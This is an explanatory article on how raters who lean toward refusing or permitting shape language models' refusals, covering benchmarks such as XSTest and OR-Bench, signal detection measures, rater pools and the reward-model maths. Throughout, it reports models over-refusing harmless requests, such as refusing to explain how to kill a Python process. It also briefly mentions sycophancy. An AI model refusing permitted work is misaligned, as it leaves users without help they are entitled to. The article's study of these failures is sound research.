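# How raters who lean toward refusing or permitting shape a model's refusals

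## What does it mean for raters to lean toward refusing or permitting?

Language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT answer most requests and refuse some. A developer usually has a written policy on which requests the model should refuse and how, but the model learns to refuse during training, largely from judgments about which responses are good. Raters make these judgments. Some raters are contractors, and a growing number are themselves language models given written instructions. The raters whose judgments go into one dataset form a rater pool.

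A pool of raters leans toward refusing or permitting when most of its mistakes are in that direction. Cautious raters call too much content unsafe or prefer refusals where an answer would have been better, while permissive raters approve content they should have rejected.

### From ratings to a trained model

In preference training, a model writes two or more responses to each request, and a rater picks the better one or scores each of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these judgments to train a separate reward model, which gives a numerical score to a response to a given request. Training adjusts the reward model to score the responses that raters preferred above the ones they rejected. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.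 Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rated pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

On a sensitive request, the rater's judgment determines whether training reinforces the refusal or the answer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) builds preference labels from an explicit ranking, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. One candidate response gives the command, and the other apologizes and declines. A rater who understands the question prefers the command, because it is helpful compliance and the refusal is unjustified. A rater who notices only the word "kill"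 sees the same two responses as harmful compliance and a justified refusal, and so prefers the apology.

### Two error rates

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should answer under the chosen reference standard, and under-refusal means answering one that it should refuse. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The under-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers, so a model that refuses everything has an under-refusal rate of zero.

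Tests therefore need both safe and unsafe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, spread over ten types such as figures of speech, video games and the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The models tested are long obsolete, but their scores show why both kinds of prompt are needed. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and nearly all the unsafe ones. A Mistral model without safety instructions fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones, a weakness that a test with only safe prompts would have missed.

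*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and three AI moderators voted on which rewrites were safe enough to keep. The benchmark has 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three large models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts as a control. Selecting prompts that models had already refused inflates the refusal rates on the hard subset, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. In a check on 100 prompts, the moderators also passed 16% of the unsafe ones and rejected 4% of the safe ones. Few harmful prompts should have been included, though, because few of the rewrites were harmful. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

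Reports now commonly give the two rates side by side. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results with and without the system prompt of its consumer product, judged against the company's usage policy. Adding the prompt raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%, and over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a public index on December 1 that likewise scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

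### Two pools with the same accuracy

The same arithmetic works for raters. Suppose two pools of raters judge which of 100 requests a model should refuse, where 80 of the requests are benign and 20 are harmful. Pool A wrongly refuses 12 benign requests and permits 1 harmful one. Pool B wrongly refuses 1 benign request and permits 12 harmful ones. A third pool, C, has no lean. Its raters get a random 13% of requests wrong, benign or harmful alike, so on average they wrongly refuse 10.4 benign requests and permit 2.6 harmful ones.

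| | Pool A | Pool B | Pool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused (of 80) | 12 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Harmful requests permitted (of 20) | 1 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Over-refusal | 15% | 1.25% | 13% |
| Under-refusal | 5% | 60% | 13% |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these pools, and neither can raw error counts. Pool C makes four times as many mistakes on benign requests as on harmful ones, which looks like caution, but only because it sees four times as many benign requests. The comparison therefore has to use error rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI content moderators, subtracts the miss rate from the false-alarm rate, which gives pool A a score of +10 percentage points, pool B about −59 and pool C zero. Real moderators can be as lopsided as these invented pools. One small model in the benchmark flagged 85% of benign content and missed 8% of harmful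 content, while another flagged 10% and missed 54%. Terms for the two patterns vary, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of AI annotators, uses "leniency bias" for the permissive one and "overcorrection" for the cautious one.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater may refuse too much because harmful and harmless requests look alike to them, or because they can tell the difference well enough but say "unsafe" at the first hint of trouble. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, separates these two things. In the theory, each request gives the rater some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the rater says "unsafe" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the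 position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of harmful requests that the rater flags and F the share of harmless ones, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (a proportion of one half becomes 0). A low c means a readiness to flag, so a cautious lean appears as a negative number. The psychologists' vocabulary runs the other way from everyday talk about safety: a "conservative" observer in signal detection hesitates to say yes, and here that observer is the one who lets things through.

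Pool A has d′ = 2.68 and c = −0.30, and pool B has d′ = 1.99 and c = 1.25. Pool B therefore leans more toward permitting and is also worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. If it kept the same ability but moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would refuse about 84% of harmful requests instead of 40%, and about 16% of benign ones. Its accuracy would fall from 87% to 84% because most of the requests are benign. Rewarding raters for accuracy alone can therefore push them toward permitting when harmful requests are rare.

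*Sensitivity or Criterion?* is about when models should act, but an earlier paper from a large technology company, *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), applied the theory to human labelers who decide whether posts break a rule against bullying. The paper argues against relying on error rates alone, because easy items drive them. A labeler whose queue is full of posts like "Happy birthday!" will have a lower false-alarm rate whatever their threshold, because nobody mistakes such posts for harassment. The paper also derives a formula for the trade-off that a threshold implies. By that formula, pool A in the example above acts as though permitting a harmful request were about nine times as bad as refusing a benign one, and pool B as though it were a third as bad.

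The model assumes two bell curves of equal width. If the requests fall into three groups (clearly fine, clearly harmful and ambiguous), the estimates go wrong. This is a awkward limitation here because the subject is so concerned with borderline requests, where refusing and complying are close in merit. A low d′ is also hard to interpret because it can come from a difficult task or from labelers who rush.

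Still, sensitivity and criterion can change separately in practice. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts and treated each refusal as a flag. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and every model shifted in that direction. Making the instructions more explicit, with a default for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and barely changed d′. The three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The study also tested models deciding whether to refuse, so applying its results to raters under different guidelines is an analogy. The analogy is plausible because a guideline that ends with "if in doubt, mark it unsafe" sets the raters' threshold without helping them recognize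 which requests are harmful.

### Noise, disagreement and coverage gaps

Pool C has random label noise, which blurs the difference between harmful and harmless. This lowers d′ but leaves c at zero. With enough data, random errors tend to average out of the raters' verdict, while a lean does not. How each kind of error carries over to a trained model is a separate question.

Raters in a pool can disagree often without the pool leaning much toward refusing or permitting. Cui and colleagues asked three crowd workers to label the 100 prompts in their check, and the workers agreed with one another only 43% of the time. But their errors went both ways. Depending on the worker, they marked 23% to 28% of the safe prompts as unsafe and 20% to 32% of the unsafe ones as safe. These error rates are probably too low, because the reference was a majority vote that included the workers' own labels.

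Raters can also agree with one another and still share a lean. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI judges looked for signs of a mental-health crisis in 3,000 items and disagreed on only 6.8% of them. Compared with a psychologist's judgments, their errors were more often false alarms than missed crises. High agreement is therefore not evidence that a pool of raters is free of lean. Majority voting works well against scattered mistakes, but it preserves a mistake that most raters share.

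A coverage gap, meaning a kind of example missing from the training data, can produce over-refusal even if every label is right. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with their answers, plus 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. No rater had marked a harmless request as harmful. The models still refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic, because the data contained no suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. Röttger and colleagues had suspected something similar in Llama 2. They thought that if "killing" appears in the safety data mostly in violent contexts, a model may learn to refuse the word, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. Anyone who blames a model's over-refusal on its raters first has to rule out a coverage gap.

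### A lean relative to what?

Every number so far depends on an earlier decision about which requests are harmful. Suppose the developer tightens its written policy so that the 12 benign requests pool A refused now count as harmful. Pool A has then refused none of the 68 benign requests and permitted 1 of the 32 harmful ones. Its score moves from +10 points to −3, which changes it from cautious to slightly permissive even though no rater changed an answer.

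One common reference for judging a rater's lean is the written policy, usually as an expert applies it, which is how *Fairness On The Ground* set its ground truth. Another is a set of gold labels, the answers that experts or the developer fix in advance for checking raters. Gold labels reflect the thresholds of the people who set them. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of posts for testing the detection of mental-health crises, annotators withheld a crisis label unless the signs were clear. A rater who flags every ambiguous post will look cautious against those labels, but might look about right against labels from a clinic that wants to hear about every possible case.

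OR-Bench ran into the same problem. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator and dropped it as too conservative, because it called many prompts toxic that the other models called safe. It agreed with two of the moderators they kept on 56% and 53% of prompts, while GPT-4 agreed with those two on 82% and 83%. Claude 3 Opus leaned cautious relative to the three remaining moderators, but those three would have leaned permissive if it had been the reference. Their choice has some outside support, since two human experts reviewed 1,319 prompts from the hard set and between them flagged only 38.

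The last kind of reference is the majority opinion of a population, such as a product's users or a country's adults. Whether raters lean toward refusing or permitting can then depend on who is recruited. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, crowd workers' demographics measurably influenced how they applied the harm labels. A pool that matches one group's majority view can be cautious by a second group's standards and permissive by a third's.

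## Which way do human rater pools lean, and why?

Some human rater pools lean toward permitting and others toward refusing. In one large dataset of chatbot conversations, ordinary people let through much of what a company's safety experts called unsafe. In a dataset of generated images, trained raters let through much of what ordinary people found harmful. The causes are less well established, but they include whom a developer recruits, what instructions the raters get, how the developer combines their answers and perhaps the mix of items they rate.

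### Crowds and experts

The chatbot dataset is DICES, which Google researchers built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. Google's in-house safety experts, who also define its guidelines for raters, supplied the gold labels. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

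The researchers aimed for a sample that was half safe and half unsafe. If the expert labels split that way, the crowd majority missed about 60% of the unsafe conversations and flagged about 8% of the safe ones. That gives a criterion c of about 0.8, a strong permissive lean.

The scoring rule makes this more surprising. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe", which should make a pool look cautious. But majority voting counteracted this by discarding problems that a minority of raters noticed and the others missed. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", but on the same assumption about the sample, only about 24% of conversations were rated "unsafe" by a majority.

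The image dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 images that text-to-image models made from adversarial prompts. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had a crowd of 637 people, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, score the images. They compared these scores with the majority vote of "policy raters", who were trained in safety guidelines. The policy raters flagged 24% of the images. They missed many images involving bias that the crowd found harmful, but did better on sexual and violent ones.

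Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the images. They wanted cases that divide opinion, so they counted six votes on each image, five from policy raters and one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe. They took evenly split images first, then those with two unsafe votes, then those with four. Since the submitter always voted "unsafe", an even split means two of the five policy raters objected and three did not. The selection therefore favored images that most policy raters had passed. The crowd's score also used the higher of two ratings, harm to oneself and harm to others, which pushes it upward. So the 24% is a poor guide to how policy raters judge images in general. The concentration of misses in bias is harder to explain this way, because the researchers selected sexual and violent images by the same rule.

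Expertise therefore does not consistently make raters stricter or more lenient. A written policy can cover harms that most people would overlook, but it can also omit harms that some people feel strongly about. A crowd may also have no lean in either direction. The crowd workers who checked prompts for OR-Bench made both kinds of error at similar rates.

### Who is in the pool

Recruitment affects the lean, though usually not by much. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, where a question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 and a question about trafficking children marked 100. A language model had written variants of each prompt at graded levels of harm, and most prompts in the final set are moderately harmful. The set has no gold labels, so it can show which raters are stricter but not which are right.

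Raters who had seen more toxic content online or used social media more heavily gave higher scores. Male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones. But these traits and the raters' psychological profiles explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the statistical model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Raters reacted most strongly to imminent, tangible dangers such as harm to children or self-harm, and less to psychological and social harms.

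Small average differences can still decide a label when only a few people rate each item. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this with the DIVE data. For each image, they drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and compared the verdicts. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that one side flagged and the other passed in at least half of the draws. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Among the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that other raters passed, or about 6%. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

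How raters lean also depends on what they are asked. DIVE's raters rated how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. They gave lower scores for themselves, and the demographic gaps were wider for those scores. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55 for harm to oneself and 0.52 for harm to others. A developer who wants raters to apply a common standard would probably get less of a demographic lean by asking about other people, but the answers would be guesses about what other people think.

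### Consistent raters and strict raters

Removing unreliable raters can change which way a pool leans. Before analyzing DICES, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In the PluriHarms data, the less consistent raters were also more permissive, so a filter for consistency would have made the pool stricter.

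*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings do not express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The same happens when people rate AI responses. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had improvised one in another 14.

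In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. On these pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Comparing the two wordings in each pair also separates noise from lean. On a pair about finding security flaws in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes canceled out, and the two wordings averaged 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording moved the pool's average by about 15 points, and more raters would not have removed the difference.

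For the link with permissiveness, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for every rater. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

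An inconsistency value near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as scores picked at random, and a value near 0 means they are close together. Most raters averaged below 1. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Age, gender, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen for it at recruitment.

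The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the score exceeded 50. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority judgments, but this appears to add the two counts together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing only the inconsistent raters, as a developer would, changes 17 verdicts, or 11%. Some of those would probably flip with any change of panel, because many prompts in the dataset score near the middle of the scale. The researchers did not run the simulation on randomly chosen halves of the pool, which would show how many.

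Strict raters may have less room to be inconsistent, because someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 cannot vary much. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for this in the simple case, where the rater uses a narrow band everywhere, because the denominator is then small too.

The inconsistency measure treats scattered scores within a theme as inconsistency, even when they reflect real differences in how harmful the prompts are. Suppose five prompts about weapons run from mild to extreme. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100. Suppose also that half of all the prompts each person rates are harmless and get a zero, while the other half get scores like these. The first rater's inconsistency is about 0.98, no better than random, and the second's is about 0.01, even though the first graded the prompts by severity and the second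 reacted to the topic. The measure can therefore mistake a rater who flags anything that mentions weapons for a reliable one, and that habit produces over-refusal. It is unknown how much of the −0.65 comes from this. Retesting the same raters on the same prompts would avoid the problem.

These scores also don't directly measure whether raters prefer refusals, because PluriHarms raters judged prompts without seeing responses. Li and colleagues chose this design because prompts do not depend on a particular model and safety filters usually screen prompts. But a rater who gives a question about self-harm 70 out of 100 may still prefer a careful, supportive answer to a refusal. Raters who judge prompts strictly are more likely to prefer refusals, but their scores don't establish that they do.

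The data support the claim that selecting raters for low inconsistency, measured this way, makes a pool more cautious. Determining whether it makes the pool more accurate would require gold labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

### Why raters flag safe replies

To know what to fix, a developer needs to know why raters differ from an expert. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover the rule that each DICES rater seemed to follow. A language model first marked which features were present in each conversation, such as a false factual claim, a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. An algorithm then looked for combinations of features that predicted when a given rater would say "unsafe". The resulting Annotator Policy Model is a short list of conditions.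 It predicts "unsafe" if a conversation meets any of them and "safe" otherwise. The researchers fitted another list to the expert labels and looked for conditions that appeared in a rater's list but not in the experts'.

Three patterns stood out, all in conversations that the experts had labeled safe:

- Some raters flagged a conversation because the user had behaved badly, even though the chatbot's reply was fine.
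- Some flagged replies that deflected or changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misreading of the task, since the raters were supposed to judge only the reply. The questionnaire may have encouraged it. The interface highlighted the chatbot's last turn, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as being about whether "the conversation" contained harmful content. Clearer instructions could fix this.

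The other two patterns seem to come from gaps in the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a racist remark, or whether a friendly question invites the user to go on. The experts accepted both kinds of response, but the raters' objections were reasonable. In training, a pool that penalizes deflections and follow-up questions would reward explicit refusals instead, and make the model less likely to ask what the user means before deciding whether to refuse.

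A third source of disagreement is a difference in values, which better instructions would not remove. To look for such differences, the researchers fitted lists to each demographic group's majority verdicts. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to the wonders of nature. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters flagged this as possible medical advice, but raters with at most a high-school education did not.

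Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear policy is hard to distinguish from a clash of values. Any rule about deflection has to favor some people's values over others'. Their method also identifies what raters disagree about but not why, so attributing a pattern to either cause is the researchers' interpretation. Their main accuracy checks used language models as raters. The rule lists reproduced those models' verdicts 71% to 83% of the time on one dataset, and correctly picked up a difference the researchers had planted between a rater told to treat weapons as safe and one told to treat drugs as safe. Each human rater gave only 350 verdicts, so some of the rules found for individuals may be due to chance.

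A more serious limit is that the lists, by design, contain only reasons for saying "unsafe". They can explain why a rater is more cautious than the experts, but the opposite disagreement is more common in DICES. For 30% of conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The study does not explain why. The experts, who define the guidelines, may have recognized violations that untrained people do not think of as unsafe, but this is a guess.

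Most demographic groups had rules that caught conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding those rules to the majority's list so that no group's concerns disappear. Since a rule can only add reasons to flag a conversation, the combined list would flag at least as many conversations as the majority's, and usually more. How answers are combined can therefore move a pool from permissive to cautious without any rater changing an answer.

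### Instructions that change

Raters in commercial work often have less guidance than the volunteers and crowd workers in these studies. In September 2025, The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* drew on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate Google's Gemini models. In a passage that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, one rater said she saw a prompt and two responses, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better and rated it for violations. She said raters usually got as little information as possible, or the guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently.

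The article's section "Loosening the guardrails on hate speech" concerns a change toward permitting. Like the tightened policy in the earlier example, a loosened policy changes the measured lean even if raters label exactly as before, but here they look more cautious. If a developer pools labels from before and after the change, the dataset contains two thresholds, and apparent disagreement between raters may come from differences between versions of the guidelines.

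Until late 2024, GlobalLogic told Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority reported that under new instructions, raters were not to skip prompts that need specialized knowledge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), Google replied that raters were to judge only the parts they understood, and that individual ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work.

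The rule could affect safety ratings even though it was not about safety. In the experiment with reworded prompts, 22% and 24% of raters changed their ratings sharply on the two technical pairs, compared with 5% on a non-technical pair. People who cannot follow a question about reactor control or software security can judge it by little except how alarming the words sound. Asking them to rate it anyway would lower their sensitivity, and might also make them too cautious about technical requests that merely sound dangerous. No published data from Gemini raters test this.

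### Distressing material

Some raters also spend their days reviewing violent or sexual content. The Guardian described a technical writer from Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst" and ended up moderating such material from Gemini. She got no warning during onboarding and had about ten minutes for each task. She developed anxiety and panic attacks.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that strain of this kind leads raters to favor responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay redirection. They propose a way to test this but present no data. If many raters worked under the same conditions, other people's labels would not cancel out the effect. Suppose strained raters produce 20% of the labels and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The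 whole pool's preference then shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many labels the developer collects.

If raters who share an employer and a schedule also make similar judgments, any estimate of the 3-point shift becomes much less precise, though the shift itself gets no larger. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a thousand raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are all illustrative, since nobody has measured such correlations among raters in preference training.

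The hypothesis predicts a permissive lean on one kind of borderline request. Given a message that hints at suicidal thoughts, a model trained on such labels should offer support where another model would give a stock refusal. In the PluriHarms data, people with more experience of toxicity online scored prompts as more harmful, which hints at the opposite lean. That finding may not apply to paid raters who choose between responses, because these people met toxicity in their private lives and were scoring prompts. Most of the evidence that this work is harmful comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that little of it concerns people who rank responses. The most direct test would track whether individual raters' preferences change as their exposure builds up, but only developers and their contractors have the records this requires.

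### How common harmful items are

There is better experimental evidence on how the mix of items in a rater's queue affects judgment, though it comes from psychology, not AI rating. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The shift persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. Making blue dots more common had the reverse effect.

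The last of their seven studies is closer to safety rating. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. By analogy, raters who see fewer harmful responses over time would start to flag borderline ones. Harmful responses become rarer as a model becomes safer, so a pool could grow more cautious just when the model needs less correction.

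However, many earlier studies of searches for rare targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, had found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback can account for the contradiction. Its participants also judged dots, and the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier dot study. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer of them blue. Their sensitivity, d′, hardly changed in either condition, so the change was almost entirely in the criterion.

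The researchers attribute the difference to what people notice in each condition. Without feedback, they notice that they are rarely saying "yes" and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more reluctant to say "yes".

The nearest equivalent of feedback for a rater pool is a set of hidden gold labels, with a message to the rater after each mistake. On this account, a pool without such checks would drift toward refusing as harmful items become rare, and a pool with frequent checks would drift toward permitting. The analogy is loose because participants in the feedback experiments judged dots and abstract shapes and were told after every trial whether they were right, while a contractor might include a gold item only occasionally.

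The order of the two conditions also mattered. Participants who began with feedback stayed more reluctant to say "yes" after it stopped, and in the experiment with shapes their later answers showed no drift toward "yes". Initial training with feedback might keep a pool from growing cautious later, but if harmful items were already rare during that training, it could also leave raters too reluctant to flag them.

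## How does a lean in the labels become a habit in the model?

Developers combine the raters' judgments, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model using the reward model's scores. Random errors mostly cancel out in this process, but a lean remains through every step and can grow on borderline requests. This follows from the standard mathematics of preference training. The most detailed experiments on these steps concern formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), so applying their results to refusals is an extrapolation.

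### Majority votes

Suppose a developer asks five raters, working independently, whether a harmless request is unsafe, and keeps the majority's answer. If each rater has a 20% chance of wrongly saying "unsafe", the chance that at least three of them do so is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if the request is borderline and cautious raters each have a 60% chance of wrongly calling it unsafe, the vote raises the error rate to about 68%. With 25 raters instead of five, the first error rate falls to 0.04% and the second rises to 85%.

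The same pool of raters can show both effects, because raters who readily say "unsafe" make few errors on plainly harmless requests and many on harmless requests that look dangerous. The arithmetic also holds only if raters judge independently. If they always give the same answer, a 20% error rate stays at 20% no matter how many vote.

Many preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair of responses, so a majority vote isn't possible. Instead, the reward model averages judgments across many similar pairs, learning how often raters prefer one kind of response to another.

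### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the reward model gives responses A and B the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the gap between each pair of scores settles at ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A.

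Only the gap between two responses' scores matters, so a rater's general harshness has no effect. If a harsh rater takes s points off every response, the gap becomes (r(A) − s) − (r(B) − s), and s cancels. A cautious lean doesn't cancel, because an overcautious rater marks an answer down for content that seems harmful, and a refusal has no such content. Let b be the advantage this gives refusals, and let D be the amount by which complying is really better. Raters then prefer the refusal with probability σ(b − D).

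| Request | D | Prefer the refusal, no lean | Prefer the refusal, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 3 | 5% | 10% |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 38% | 57% |
| Clearly harmful | −3 | 95% | 98% |

The lean makes raters choose refusal more often on every request, but it changes the majority's choice only on borderline requests, where complying is better by less than b. A developer who checked this reward model only on clear-cut pairs would find that it ranked them all correctly.

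Unlike a lean, random noise can't reverse a preference as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If a random share ε of the labels is wrong, the preference rate p becomes ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which is closer to one half but still on the same side. With 20% of labels flipped, the preference for refusing on the borderline request rises from 38% to 43%. The refusal still scores below the answer, but the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. A flip rate of 20% is at the high end, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

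### From scores to behavior

The last step looks for a model that earns high scores without straying too far from where it started. In the usual formulation, RLHF maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much the model's distribution of responses has changed. The number β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β makes change cheaper. The ideal solution has a simple form, in which each response's new probability is proportional to

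old probability × e^(β × reward)

DPO optimizes the same objective (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026, *Alignment Tampering*), so in the ideal case the result applies to it too.

To get a formula for refusals, assume that all refusals of a given request have one score and all compliant answers have another. The gap between them is b − D. Dividing the new probability of refusing by the new probability of complying gives

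new odds of refusing = old odds of refusing × e^(β(b − D))

Suppose a model starts out refusing the borderline request (D = 0.5) 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and β = 5. Without a lean, training multiplies the odds by e^(−2.5), or 0.08, and the refusal rate falls to 0.9%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random instead, the rate falls to 2.5%. With a lean of b = 0.8, training multiplies the odds by e^(1.5), or 4.5, and the rate rises to 33%, even though only 57% of raters prefer the refusal.

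The outcome depends heavily on β:

| Optimization pressure | No lean | 20% random flips | Lean of b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 13% |
| β = 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 33% |
| β = 10 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 69% |

Harder optimization repairs most of the damage from noise but worsens the damage from a lean. More labels would not change these numbers, because the calculation already assumes the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly. Noise still does some harm. On a clearly harmful request (D = −3), a model that starts out refusing 10% of the time would end up refusing almost exactly 100% of the time with clean labels, and 98% of the time with 20% of the labels flipped.

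These values of β are illustrative. In the formatting experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) set 1/β to 0.1 (β = 10) for DPO and started it at 0.01 (β = 100) for PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. But real training runs can stop well short of the ideal solution, so the formula doesn't predict actual refusal rates.

Taking a majority vote before training would strengthen the lean. If five independent raters judged each pair and 57% of raters preferred the refusal, the refusal would win the majority vote in 64% of pairs. A reward model trained on those results would learn a wider gap between the two responses' scores, and the refusal rate would end at 65% instead of 33%.

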